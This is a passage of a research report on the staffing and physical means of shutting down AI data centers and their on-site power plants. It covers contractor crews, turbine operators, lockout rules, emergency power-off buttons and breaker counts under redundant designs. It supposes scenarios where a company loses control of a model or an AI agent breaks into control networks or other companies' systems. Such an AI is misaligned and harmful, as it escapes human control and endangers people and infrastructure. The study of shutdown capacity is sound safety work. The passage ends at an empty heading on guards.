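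Written procedures for electrical work are harder to classify. A method of procedure, the approved script for work on live equipment, sets out exactly how technicians must do a task. A client that wrote these scripts for a contractor's crew would come closer to supervising the crew under the labor board's rule. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) has proposed a separate test for wage law that would disregard contract terms on workplace safety protocols.

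Giving orders to a contractor's workers in an emergency would probably not make the client their joint employer. Under the NLRB's rule, control that a client exercises only on isolated occasions is not "substantial", so one urgent order to open a breaker should not be enough. A greater difficulty is that the night crew may not know the client when it calls, if it normally goes through the contractor's supervisors. The rule concerns a company's duties to workers and does not determine whose order a technician must follow.

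The law has changed repeatedly and may change again. In 2023 the board adopted a broader standard, under which indirect control could be enough, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2024 before it took effect. In February 2026 the board found that Browning-Ferris, a waste company, jointly employed recycling workers with a staffing firm. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Browning-Ferris Saga Returns With Joint Employer Ruling* (2026) explains that the board applied a test from 2015 because an appeals court had told it to.

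Google lost a similar case that April. The board ruled that Google and Accenture Flex jointly employed a group of workers and ordered Google to bargain with their union, according to SHRM, a human resources association. The workers write and design content remotely and do no data center work. Google argued that it no longer set standards for their pay and benefits, but the board held that it was too late to reopen the question. Google said it would appeal. The board based its ruling on Google's old policies, so the case is a poor guide to how it would treat a data center contractor now.

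A union is also challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court. *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, by Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal, explains the union's argument that a client's right to control workers should be enough to make it a joint employer, even if it never uses that right. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the rule, listed the case as pending in March. If the union wins, clients will have a reason to remove some powers over workers from their contracts. The board itself is likely to move away from the union's position. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expects the board to reconsider union-friendly precedents.

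### Whether contracting makes refusal easier

Contract workers may have less reason to be loyal to an AI company. Wait told DCD her status at Google made her feel like an outcast. Google employees said contract technicians used to have a chance of a permanent job, but that this had stopped about two years earlier. A technician who owns no stock in the client and can't expect a career there loses less by defying it. If the client bars a facilities technician from one site, the contractor may also be able to find them work at another.

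But that last protection is weak. A guard employed by G4S told DCD the company could transfer people it considered troublemakers to a site 50 miles from home, or give them shifts they couldn't work, until they quit. Direct employment doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Several of Google's own long-serving data center staff told DCD they were disillusioned and thinking of leaving.

The effect of weak loyalty also depends on who wants the data center shut down. A crew with little attachment to an AI company's leaders might be more willing to disobey them if they were using its systems to seize power, but could be slower to help if the company had lost control of a model and was asking for the shutdown. The Modis workers organized effectively over pay, but there is no sign that any of them refused an order about the equipment or switched anything off in protest.

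One reason to think contracting weakens the check is that clients can easily replace individual workers. Wait was off the data center floor a day after her post, and an agency that wants to drop someone on a three-month contract can let the contract expire. Replacing a whole crew is harder. Background checks and other steps took at least two weeks for each Modis technician, and basic training took about a month. Wait thought that a strike by all the contract technicians would cause Google trouble for a month or more. Critical facilities technicians would probably be even harder to replace, because people with electrical skills are in short supply. But in an emergency that lasts hours, a company would only need to keep a technician away from the controls, not find a replacement.

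Contract workers may also know less about what is happening in the data center. DCD found that managers commonly told Modis technicians to talk with Google's employees only about the job at hand, and not to contact Google's human resources department or whistleblower lines. Short contracts gave them little time to learn what was normal. Google's later limits on access to internal systems probably reduced what they could see.

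Hiring everyone directly would solve only part of this problem. An Oracle employee at Abilene does not work for OpenAI, and a SpaceX employee at Colossus does not work for Anthropic, so even someone with a secure job might have no idea what a model was doing.

Lack of information is probably a bigger obstacle than loyalty to the AI company. Even a technician willing to open a breaker would first need to know that something was wrong. The evidence from Google is limited because it comes mainly from hardware technicians in 2021, not from the people who run the power equipment.

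## Who runs the power plants next to data centers

A data center that makes its own electricity has a second crew to run the turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. The crew's employer often owns none of the computers. It may be the data center's developer, a firm that rents out turbines, an outside power company or a specialist that runs plants for other owners.

### Crusoe's crew at Abilene

Crusoe hires its own people for the gas plant at the Stargate campus in Abilene. Crusoe's *Control Room Operator* (2026), a job posting from April, describes an operator who coordinates everything that happens on a shift, from cold starts to emergencies, "with limited supervision". Candidates generally need at least ten years of power plant experience, and the job pays $50 to $58 an hour.

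Two other postings cover the people who work outside the control room. Crusoe's *Turbine/Station Operator* (2025) describes rotating shifts that staff the plant around the clock. The operator walks the site to look for problems, answers alarms and runs the "black start" generators, small machines that supply the power to start a turbine when no other source is available. Crusoe's *Operations & Maintenance Technician III* adds repair work, on 12-hour rotating shifts. The technician is also responsible for opening and closing circuit breakers to run the system and to isolate equipment.

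All three jobs come with Crusoe stock, which gives the crew a stake in the company that contract technicians usually lack.

Job postings are imperfect evidence about a plant. The technician posting describes the plant as "simple cycle", meaning gas turbines drive the generators and their hot exhaust goes to waste. But the posting also lists heat recovery steam generators, which capture that heat and are normally part of a combined-cycle plant, where the steam drives a second turbine. The 2025 posting mentions waste gas from oil fields, which Crusoe used as fuel in its earlier business. Crusoe probably reused text written for other sites.

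The Abilene campus also has a grid connection, so the plant crew could stop every turbine without shutting down the campus, as long as the grid could carry the load.

### A shift in the control room

The control-room operator works at the screens of a distributed control system, a network of computers that displays temperatures, pressures and output and sends commands to valves, motors and breakers. Technicians outside check what the screens can't show. At Abilene they inspect each system every shift and record vibration, fluid levels and water chemistry.

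To start a gas turbine, the operator selects a unit and the control system carries out the sequence. A starter motor spins the shaft, air clears any leftover gas from the machine, and the burners light. The turbine speeds up until its generator is synchronized with the site's power system. Then the generator's breaker closes and the unit starts to supply power.

In a normal stop, the control system lowers the output, opens the breaker and shuts off the fuel, then keeps the shaft turning slowly while it cools. In an emergency, the operator can "trip" the unit, which closes the fuel valve and opens the breaker within seconds. The control system also trips the unit automatically when it detects a dangerous fault.

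For most of a shift, the operator watches trends, keeps logs, adjusts settings and decides which machines the mechanics can work on. Before the mechanics start, the operator issues a lockout, an instruction to secure the equipment in the off position with a physical lock and attach a warning tag.

On the public grid, orders to start and stop usually come from outside the plant. A regional grid operator works out how much power it needs, and the plant's owner or a dispatch desk passes the instruction to the control room. A plant that supplies only a data center has no such dispatcher. Automatic governors on its turbines add or cut fuel as the servers' demand changes. The control-room operator mainly decides how many units to keep running and how much spare capacity to hold, based on what the data center expects to use and within the limits set by the plant manager and the supply contract.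 An order to stop everything would be so unusual that most operators would probably call the manager before acting on it.

The plant and the data hall also affect each other through the wires, faster than anyone could make a phone call. The turbine shafts slow down if the servers suddenly draw more power than the turbines are producing, and speed up if a hall suddenly stops drawing power. Too large a change in speed can trip the turbines. Batteries supply or absorb the difference in power until the governors adjust the turbines' output, and replace lost power when a turbine fails.

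A data center responds automatically when its power plant stops. The utility AEP Ohio plans to supply fuel cells to Amazon and Cologix data centers. In its application to the state regulator, which WOSU (2025) quotes, AEP Ohio promises that if the fuel cells fail, the customer will reduce its demand or start its own generators "virtually instantaneously". This is meant to keep the data centers from suddenly drawing too much from the grid. But the same response would undo a deliberate shutdown of the fuel cells, so anyone who wanted the servers off would also need the crew inside the data center.

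### Shared ownership at Southaven

The main power site for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, while the data center is just north of the state line in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. SpaceXAI is the AI business that SpaceX formed after buying xAI.

The power site is a former Duke Energy plant that xAI bought in 2025. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that pictures of the data center that summer showed neither turbines nor a substation. Medium-voltage lines bring the power across the border, and batteries near the data center help manage it.

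Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. That month, opponents in a dispute over air permits asked a court to stop the turbines, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. By stopping the turbines, the people in the Southaven control room could therefore leave Colossus 2 with only its batteries and any backup generators. Their counterparts at Abilene could not do this to the data center there.

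The distance affects coordination between the two crews more than it affects either crew's ability to stop the servers. To stop the turbines by hand, a technician at the data center would have to cross the state line and get through another gate, or call the plant and persuade someone there to do it. But the technician could also open the breakers where the lines enter the data center. Either crew can therefore interrupt the supply without the other's agreement.

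The power plant crew and the data center crew may not have the same employer. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that xAI was renting about 240 megawatts of turbines at Colossus 1 from Solaris, a publicly traded company that owns a fleet of them. Another 900 megawatts were to belong to Stateline, a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI. In February 2026, Solaris still listed a partner with 49.9% of Stateline in its results (Solaris Energy Infrastructure, 2026). Since Solaris operates the venture, the turbine crews probably work for Solaris or its contractors.

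Solaris has the larger share, but it would find it hard to defy its partner. xAI accounted for 67% of the capacity in Solaris's order book in 2025. SpaceX may also need Solaris less in future. Cleanview found in SpaceX's filings that the company agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile gas turbines for about $2 billion. It had already committed $925 million to other turbines. If SpaceX runs these turbines with its own staff, people from two companies could work at the same plant.

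By July, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 megawatts, or roughly 26 megawatts per turbine. SpaceXAI then agreed with the state to remove all 69, Nguyen (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. It had shut down 11 of them by the end of August, according to Bennett (2026) in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*.

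The state has permitted 41 permanent units in their place. Eight of them are 50-megawatt machines from PROENERGY, a company that builds and operates gas plants. In November, *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the installation of eight refurbished jet engines, which are probably these machines. xAI has also ordered five much larger turbines totaling 1,900 megawatts. Those five could produce more power than the 69 did, so an operator who had to stop the units one at a time would finish much sooner.

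The separation between plant and servers may also shrink. xAI already owns a warehouse on the Mississippi side, and Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven in the fall of 2026, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026).

### Power companies with a single customer

Some technology companies leave the plant to an energy company and buy the electricity. The largest example is Kilby, a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant planned for west Texas next to a Microsoft data center. Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) reports that the oil company Chevron is developing it with Joulent, the power business of the investment firm Engine No. 1. A Chevron subsidiary will sell the power directly to the data center for 20 years. The plant is due in 2028 and will start without a grid connection, though the developers have bought the equipment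 to add one. Until the plant is connected, batteries will serve as a "synthetic reserve" for sudden changes in demand and for turbines that shut down unexpectedly.

Under this kind of contract, Microsoft is a customer of the people who run the turbines. It can stop taking power at any time by switching off its own equipment, but it has no direct authority over the plant's control room. Chevron could also stop the supply without sending anyone into the data center, though it would probably owe Microsoft a lot of money if it did so without good reason. If the AI on the servers belonged to one of Microsoft's customers, that customer would be two contracts away from the plant.

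Smaller suppliers make similar deals. PROPWR, a subsidiary of the oilfield company ProPetro, has a long-term contract to supply 60 megawatts to a hyperscale operator in the Midwest, using gas-fueled piston engines and batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Propwr secures contract for natural gas BESS hybrid* (2025) gave the planned start as the second quarter of 2026. ProPetro had set up the subsidiary less than a year before announcing the contract, with equipment meant for oil fields and industrial sites, so its crews may well have more experience with engines than with data centers.

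Will-Power, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams, is responsible for building and operating a 200-megawatt plant for Meta in New Albany, Ohio. The plant, Socrates South, is not physically connected to the grid, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). Cleanview reports that Socrates South and a sister plant together have 60 generating units, a mix of small turbines and piston engines.

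### Specialists who run plants for others

An owner with no power plant experience can hire a company to run its plant. NAES, the largest such operator in the United States, advertises experience at more than 150 North American plants in *Power Plant Operations & Maintenance*. One of them is Elwood Energy in Illinois, a simple-cycle plant with nine large turbines that sells its power on the open market. Power Technology reports that PROENERGY designs, builds and operates all of the power producer WattBridge's plants, including the six-turbine Mark One station in Texas.

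These plants serve the grid, but a data center could use the same arrangement. One company would own the turbines and another would employ the crew. The owner could replace the operating company when the contract ended, and individual operators might stay on under a new employer. In an emergency, the owner would normally call the contractor's plant manager, as a data center's client would call the supervisors of its contract technicians.

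Even a plant with its own full crew relies on outsiders for the biggest jobs. Brattle's *2025 CONE Report for PJM* (2025), a cost study for the grid operator in much of the eastern United States, assumes that the turbine's manufacturer does major maintenance under a long-term agreement. The agreement schedules this work by how many hours a turbine has run or how many times it has started.

### How many people a plant needs

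Elwood is a useful benchmark because NAES reports the size of its full staff. In 2017, 15 full-time employees ran the plant around the clock. If each worked about 1,800 hours a year, they would provide 27,000 hours, enough for an average of three people at any time.

The night crew would be smaller. Covering one post at all hours takes about five employees, so ten of the 15 could cover two posts, and the other five would handle management and daytime maintenance. At night, two people would then run nine turbines, each of which can produce more than 100 megawatts. One would probably be in the control room and the other outside.

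A plant made of small units needs more people for its size. In a letter supporting Socrates South, Ohio Senate President McColley said the plant would create 40 permanent full-time operating jobs. By the same calculation, an average of eight people would be on site, or about four at night if half of the jobs are day jobs. Socrates South would have more than ten times as many workers per megawatt as Elwood.

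The difference is probably exaggerated, because McColley was arguing for the plant and had reason to give a high number. But some of it is real. Elwood's turbines are a type that often runs only when demand is high, while Socrates South has to supply a data center all day. Socrates South also has many more machines to service. At a plant with hundreds of piston engines, mechanics could easily outnumber control-room operators.

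Combined-cycle plants get more electricity from the same gas than plants with only gas turbines, but they need people to run the added boilers, steam turbine and water treatment. They also take longer to start. Crusoe's job posting for a control-room operator includes testing the chemistry of the steam and cooling water, which a plant with only gas turbines largely avoids. If AI companies replace their temporary turbines with combined-cycle plants to save fuel, the night crew may grow even as the number of generating units falls.

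### Plants that someone runs from elsewhere

Many gas plants no longer need an operator nearby to start or stop. PROENERGY's *Remote Operations Centers* (2025) advertises two control rooms, in Sedalia, Missouri, and Houston, Texas, whose staff can start, stop and troubleshoot turbines at many sites. A remote start takes less than ten minutes. PROENERGY's *Operations and Maintenance* lists services for owners ranging from remote operation to a complete on-site crew. According to TMCnet (2024), operators at a similar EthosEnergy center start and stop plants over an encrypted connection.

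Some plants have nobody on site. GE Digital's *Remote Operations* (2020) lists a customer with "zero-staff simple cycle peaking units" in a coastal area exposed to storms. Another customer starts a distant gas plant remotely and checks that it is working before sending an operator there.

These are all sales materials, which show what the technology can do but not how many owners use it this way. The unstaffed units in GE's example are also peaking plants, which the grid needs only part of the time. If one fails to start, other plants can make up for it. A failure matters more at a plant that is a data center's only source of power, so its owner has good reason to pay for a crew.

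Fuel cells come closer to running a data center without a local control room. They turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. AEP Ohio is to install 228 of them, totaling 72.9 megawatts, at an Amazon data center in Hilliard, Ohio. The City of Hilliard's *Data Center Fuel Cells FAQs* explains that AEP Ohio will own and operate the system while Amazon pays for it. Bloom Energy makes the fuel cells and will maintain them, according to WYSO's *AEP Ohio proposes onsite fuel-cell power generation for AWS, Cologix data centers* (2025).

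A remote center will control the units, according to AEP Ohio's *Scioto Darby Creek Road Fuel Cell System Project*. If sensors detect something abnormal, they cut off the fuel and shut down the affected parts. An operator at the center can also order an emergency stop, which puts the system on standby and ends its supply of power. Staff must then inspect the equipment before it returns to service. Since Bloom will do the maintenance, the operators at the center may work for Bloom, even though AEP Ohio is legally the operator.

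The possibilities differ by type of plant, though individual sites vary:

| Type of plant | Work that needs people on site | Can a remote center start and stop it? | Can it run with nobody there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbines | Inspections, repairs, deliveries | Yes | Yes, as some peaking plants do |
| Piston engines | Frequent servicing of many machines | Usually | Between services, if the owner accepts the risk |
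| Fuel cells | Inspection after a shutdown; new power modules about every five years | Yes | Probably, for most of the time |
| Combined-cycle plant | Care of boilers, steam turbine and water chemistry | In part | Rarely |

Nuclear plants are the opposite extreme, since federal rules require licensed operators in the control room whenever a reactor is running.

If operators at a plant walked out or ignored an order, the company could ask the remote center to start or stop the turbines instead. PROENERGY has a second center that backs up the first, so it could also bypass the staff at one center by using the other. But remote control could also let two or three people in an office shut down plants in several states.

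People at the turbines can still switch a unit to local control, lock out its breaker or close its fuel valve by hand, and remote operators can't undo that. On an isolated site, they would also control how soon the power came back, because a plant that has stopped completely needs its black start generators to restart. At a plant with no crew, nobody can do any of this until someone arrives.

### The gas supply and other people outside the fence

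Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells all depend on the people who run the gas pipelines. According to AEP Ohio's description of the Hilliard project, the gas company will monitor pressure and flow at all hours and can close valves on the pipeline remotely. Someone at the site could also stop all 228 fuel cells by closing a manual gas valve.

Closing a valve farther up the pipeline would take longer to affect the plant, because the pipe downstream still holds gas under pressure. It might not stop the plant at all if the turbines can burn a second fuel. Brattle's study assumes that new peaking plants will keep enough fuel oil on site to run continuously for three days, a reserve that plants burning only gas don't have.

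At some sites, the gas supplier and the power producer are the same company. Chevron is to build a gas pipeline of about 20 miles to Kilby. For Socrates the Younger, another plant for Meta in New Albany, Williams will provide the gas, the pipeline, the compression and 340 megawatts of generation, according to Argus' *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026). Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) reports that the plant will also have 116 megawatts of batteries to handle changes in demand and unplanned outages. Williams executives could therefore stop the supply through either the pipeline staff or the plant crew. If both groups refused an order from Meta, Meta would have no separate gas company to turn to.

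Other outsiders can affect a plant more slowly. Turbine operators at Abilene receive deliveries of diesel and of ammonia, which cleans the exhaust. Without ammonia, the turbines could keep running but might exceed their pollution limits. Manufacturers could delay spare parts or major maintenance, which would gradually reduce a plant's output. These suppliers could make it difficult to run a plant for months against their wishes, but in an emergency lasting hours, what happens depends on the people who can reach a fuel valve, a breaker or the controls that operate them.

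## How a breaker is opened, and who is allowed to open it

Data center technicians open large breakers mostly for maintenance. They switch off one set of power equipment, work on it and put it back into service while the servers run on another set. The procedure protects both the technicians and the servers' power supply. Anyone using the same breakers to stop an AI system would have to depart from much of that procedure.

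### A planned operation, step by step

Suppose a technician has to replace a part in the switchgear that feeds a data hall. Details vary by owner, but a typical job goes like this:

1. The technician, or a contractor, files a request that names the equipment, the reason for the work and the hours it will be out of service.
2. An engineer writes a method of procedure, the script for the job. It lists each breaker by its label, the order of the steps, the meter reading to expect after each one and how to back out if a reading is wrong.
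3. The facilities manager approves the script. The tenant may have to agree too, which can take days or weeks.
4. Just before starting, the crew notifies the operations center so that staff there expect the alarms. The crew also checks that the other power path is healthy and that nobody else is working on it.
5. Two people go to the switchgear. One reads out a step. The other, who is qualified on that equipment, points to the breaker's label, repeats the instruction and opens the breaker once the first person confirms it. At some sites they do this from a screen, at a safe distance from the equipment.
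6. They check the meters. The path they opened should read zero, and the other path should have picked up its load.
7. They lock the breaker in the open position and test that the equipment is dead before anyone touches it.

When the repair is finished, the crew goes through a similar script in reverse.

The second person is there to catch simple mistakes, which are easy to make in front of a row of nearly identical cabinets. *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure*, a 2017 presentation from the engineers' association IEEE, warns that turning the wrong handle can cause an outage. The federal rules for ordinary electrical work don't require a second person to check the switching, but many owners do. In a building with two critical facilities technicians on duty at night, one switching job would occupy both.

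AI systems may someday write the scripts. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 55% of data center operators would trust a suitably trained AI system to draft operating procedures.

### What the lock does

Most of these steps are company practice, but federal law requires the last one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the requirements in *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The crew must disconnect the equipment from every source of electricity, release any dangerous stored energy and normally put a lock and a tag on each switch they used to disconnect it. A qualified person then checks that the equipment can't restart and tests it for voltage. Above 600 volts, that person must also check that the tester works before and after the test. Until someone has locked or tagged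 the equipment, workers must treat it as live.

The employer has to keep a written copy of the procedure. *OSHA compliance in data centers*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, also recommends separate lockout procedures for particular equipment where needed.

Under the OSHA rule, push buttons and other control devices can't be the only means of disconnecting equipment for repairs. A technician can stop the current by opening a breaker from a screen, but someone still has to go to the switchgear and secure it before work can begin.

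A lock would also be useful in an emergency shutdown because it keeps the breaker open even if someone elsewhere or a computer sends a command to close it. ABB, an electrical equipment maker, describes adding a second lockout in the control software so that every operator can see it, but this would be little help if the software itself were the problem.

Normally, only the worker who put on a lock may remove it or supervise its removal. If that worker is absent, the employer can have another qualified person remove it, but must first confirm the absence and then tell the worker that the lock is gone before they resume work there. An employer that wanted the power back could therefore send the worker home and have someone else remove the lock. The rule protects people working on equipment, but it gives them no right to keep a data center switched off.

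### Who counts as qualified

OSHA defines a qualified person as someone with training and demonstrated skill in the construction, operation and hazards of electrical equipment. J. J. Keller's *Key definitions for general industry and construction* adds that a person may well be qualified on some equipment but not on other equipment. For example, a technician who maintains UPS units might not be qualified on the high-voltage switchgear outside. OSHA doesn't issue a license for this, so in practice the employer trains its workers and decides which equipment each may work on.

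Only qualified people may work on live parts. But switching a breaker in a closed cabinet normally doesn't expose anyone to them, so the safety rules restrict who may repair a breaker more than who may switch it off. NFPA 70E, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for electrical safety at work, similarly generally permits normal operation of well-maintained equipment with its doors closed, but calls for a signed permit for most work on exposed live parts. A qualified technician who opened a breaker safely but without approval would therefore break the employer's rules but might not break OSHA's.

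NFPA 70E is a voluntary standard, but OSHA uses it to judge hazards. OSHA (2025) cited it in a letter about "hot swappable" units, which plug into a live busway (a long enclosed power bar). The standard warns that plugging in or removing such a unit can cause an arc flash, an explosive release of heat and light when current jumps through the air. The employer must switch off the busway first unless that is infeasible or creates greater hazards, and only a qualified employee may plug in or remove a unit while the busway is live. Many data centers feed their racks from busways, so a hardware technician who connects racks may need some electrical qualification.

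Data center owners have long relied on the exception for infeasible shutdowns. In an undated article, the lawyer Eric Conn explained that OSHA had traditionally let them do maintenance near live parts where the computers had to run around the clock, but that recent enforcement suggested OSHA might stop allowing this. Mission Critical Magazine's *Data center energized electrical work* describes a case in which OSHA cited the insurer The Hartford and its maintenance contractor for serious violations. Company policy at The Hartford had required the contractor's electricians to work inside live panels without cutting power to the computers.

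Safety law therefore gives technicians a legitimate reason to insist on switching off the equipment they are about to repair, but it doesn't help them switch off a whole data hall to stop an AI system.

The crew of an on-site power plant works under a separate OSHA rule, which covers generating installations that only qualified employees can enter (eCFR, *Electric power generation, transmission, and distribution*, 2020).

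### Automatic trips and remote commands

A breaker can also open automatically. Protective relays measure the current and voltage, and when they detect a short circuit, they signal the breaker's trip coil. The coil releases a spring that pulls the contacts apart, typically within about a tenth of a second. Engineers try to set the relays so that the breaker nearest the fault opens first, which keeps as much of the building running as possible.

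OSHA's rules on the use of electrical equipment forbid workers to close a tripped breaker by hand until they know it is safe. They can close it without an inspection if the cause was clearly an overload and not a fault.

A remote command can use the same trip coil. An operator selects the breaker on a screen and confirms the choice, and the control system sends the signal. If the breakers can be operated remotely, one person could open many of them in the time it would take to walk to the first. As with turbines, someone on site can often block remote commands by setting larger switchgear to local control.

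The script and the approvals do not physically prevent a remote command. In practice, a remote command depends on the operator's permissions in the software and a working control network. If an AI system had broken into that network, having the people at the switchgear open the breaker would be safer than sending a remote command.

### The emergency power-off button

Some data halls have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, which needs no script. It is often large and red, and mounted near an exit. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains that the button exists to protect firefighters, who need a quick way to make sure the electrical system is dead.

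Lamendola points out in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that opening the building's main breaker isn't enough, because backup power would keep the servers running. The button therefore has to act closer to the servers. In most cases it trips breakers at the UPS output, according to a contributor to *Data center*, an electricians' forum thread. One press can then stop all the servers in a room or zone, with no backup to take over, but a large campus has many rooms.

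The National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt as law, requires only some computer rooms to have a means of cutting the power. Article 645 lets owners use more flexible wiring, especially in the space under a raised floor where cooling air flows. In return, according to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, owners must provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in each zone, along with its dedicated air conditioning. Owners who follow the code's ordinary wiring rules don't need this disconnect.

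The 2026 edition doesn't change that, according to *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, by a building official who writes as jar546. The draft moved the conditions to a different section but left owners free to avoid them. The official also admits to wrongly enforcing the requirement for years because no designer pointed out that a project followed the ordinary wiring rules, so some data centers may have buttons they never needed.

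An exception also lets some owners use the flexible wiring without installing the button. It applies to computer systems that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or "business continuity", a term broad enough to cover many commercial data centers. EC&M lists five conditions for the exception. Three concern fire detection, fire suppression and cabling. The other two are an approved procedure for removing power from the room, and qualified people continuously available to tell emergency responders how to do it.

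At these sites, trained people take the place of the button. An owner who uses the exception can't rely on guards alone at night unless the guards can reach a qualified person, who may not have to be on site to count as "available." An owner who follows the ordinary wiring rules avoids this condition too.

Operators often avoid installing an emergency power-off button because one press can cut power despite all their spare equipment. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers dread the buttons as single points of failure. According to TechTarget's *emergency power off EPO button*, accidental presses were historically a major cause of outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. A press also gives the computers no time to shut down properly, which can prolong recovery.

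Some people have pressed the emergency power-off button to sabotage a data center. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes how the industry, after years of argument, persuaded the National Fire Protection Association to stop requiring the buttons at exit doors.

An AI company that hosts government work may need an emergency shutoff in the halls used for that work, even where the electrical code does not require one. Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)* reproduces a security requirement for cloud services used by federal agencies. It requires shutoff switches near more than one exit, covered to prevent accidental use and protected against unauthorized use. STIG Viewer's *Environmental IA Controls* (2024), a US military checklist, requires a labeled master switch or emergency cutoff near the main entrance of the computer area.

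A button gives more people the means to stop a data hall. A hardware technician who never operates the switchgear could press it, and so could a guard with access to the room.

### Why one open breaker rarely stops the computers

Without a button, a crew would have to deal with the spare equipment. For example, a data center whose computers draw 100 megawatts might have a 2N power system, with two complete power paths, A and B, that can each carry the full 100 megawatts. Each server takes power from both paths, which share the load equally in this example. Opening a path here means opening all of its breakers between the UPS and the servers.

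| What happens | Load on path A | Load on path B | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 50 MW | 50 MW | On |
| A crew opens path A | 0 | 100 MW | On |
| The grid fails | 50 MW, from batteries and then generators | 50 MW, from batteries and then generators | On |
| The grid fails while path A is open | 0 | 100 MW, from batteries and then generators | On |
| A crew opens both paths | 0 | 0 | Off |

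If each path's batteries could supply 100 megawatts for five minutes, they would hold about 8.3 megawatt-hours (100 MW × 5/60 hours). With both paths sharing the load, the batteries would last about ten minutes, far longer than the generators need to start.

The number of breakers depends mainly on the voltage. Large sites use three-phase power, for which the current is roughly the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of 3. At 33,000 volts, 100 megawatts is about 1,750 amperes, which a single breaker can carry. But a breaker at that voltage would normally be upstream of the backup equipment.

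On the servers' side of the UPS, at 415 volts, the same 100 megawatts is about 139,000 amperes. If each breaker could carry 4,000 amperes, a common rating for a large one, each path would need at least 35. To stop all the servers, a crew would have to open the breakers on both paths, at least 70 in total. At two minutes each, one team would need at least 2 hours and 20 minutes.

An N+1 design has less spare capacity. The same 100 megawatts could run on eleven 10-megawatt UPS units, one more than necessary. If one unit goes out of service, the other ten carry the load. If a second goes out, the remaining nine can carry only 90 megawatts, so the crew or the control software has to switch off some servers before the units overload, though most of the data center could stay on.

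Donnellan and colleagues found that 44% of operators most often use 2N for their power equipment and 40% use N+1. They expect high equipment costs and lack of space to encourage wider use of N+1, especially in newer facilities with densely packed racks.

Spare equipment doesn't always work. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a separate Uptime report (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), lists the most common causes of major power outages reported by 129 operators: UPS failures (39%), transfer switch failures (34%) and generator failures (28%). Opening a breaker upstream of the backup might therefore turn off some servers, but nobody could count on it.

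### Backup at AI training sites

The outage analysis reports that companies built some large AI training sites quickly, with designs similar to cryptocurrency mines and relatively little protection against failures. More recent evidence points toward better-protected designs, such as Tier III, Uptime's second-highest class. A crew at a Tier III site can take any piece of power equipment out of service for planned maintenance without stopping the computers.

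The analysis doesn't include the number of AI sites in each group. Most AI sites are new, their designs vary widely, and Uptime does not yet know how often they fail or why.

Training can tolerate interruptions better than most computing. Operators already stop training runs when computer parts fail, and they can resume from a saved copy of the model. An outage wastes expensive computing time but may not affect any customers. These losses grow with the size of the run, which probably explains why companies are starting to pay for more backup power.

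Inference, or running a trained model for its users, needs high reliability, according to Donnellan and colleagues. An AI agent breaking into other companies' systems would most likely run on computers used for inference. People may therefore need to cut the power most urgently at the sites with the most backup power, though some companies will use the same campus for both training and inference.

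### When staff don't follow the procedure

One open breaker rarely stops the computers, but mistakes still cause many outages, partly because crews do much of their switching while part of the system is already out of service. If path A is off for repairs and someone opens the wrong breaker on path B, the servers that breaker feeds lose their only supply.

In the outage analysis, 92% of 220 operators said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages over the past three years. When 199 operators were asked for the most common ways this had happened, the top two answers were staff failing to follow procedures (59%) and incorrect procedures or processes (36%), while 23% named insufficient staff.

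Operators could choose up to three answers, so these figures don't mean that ignored procedures caused 59% of outages. Many respondents were probably managers, who may be quicker to blame a technician than a procedure they approved. But the ranking was the same in previous years.

Mistakes outside the power system can be just as disruptive. In late 2025, a procedural error during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center led to an 11-hour outage for CME, which operates financial exchanges, and disrupted trading around the world.

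In Uptime's 2026 survey, 89% of operators who had experienced a significant outage said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. Technicians therefore learn to follow the script exactly, and to stop and call someone when a reading doesn't match.

That training reduces accidental shutdowns, but it probably also makes technicians less willing to switch off a data hall on their own judgment. Many emergency procedures cover how to restore power or cooling, as Microsoft's did in Sydney, so they often don't help with a shutdown. A crew could act faster and with less risk if the owner had already approved a script for turning everything off.

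## Security guards and control of the gates and doors

Guards control the gates and many of the doors that someone would have to pass through to open a breaker by hand. Heslin and Lawrence (2019), in *Physical security*, report that 94% of data centers have guards around the clock, based on a 2017 Uptime Institute survey of about 50 organizations, before the AI building boom. Job postings that mention both "physical security" and "data centers" have nearly quadrupled since early 2020, according to *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026).

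### Who the guards work for

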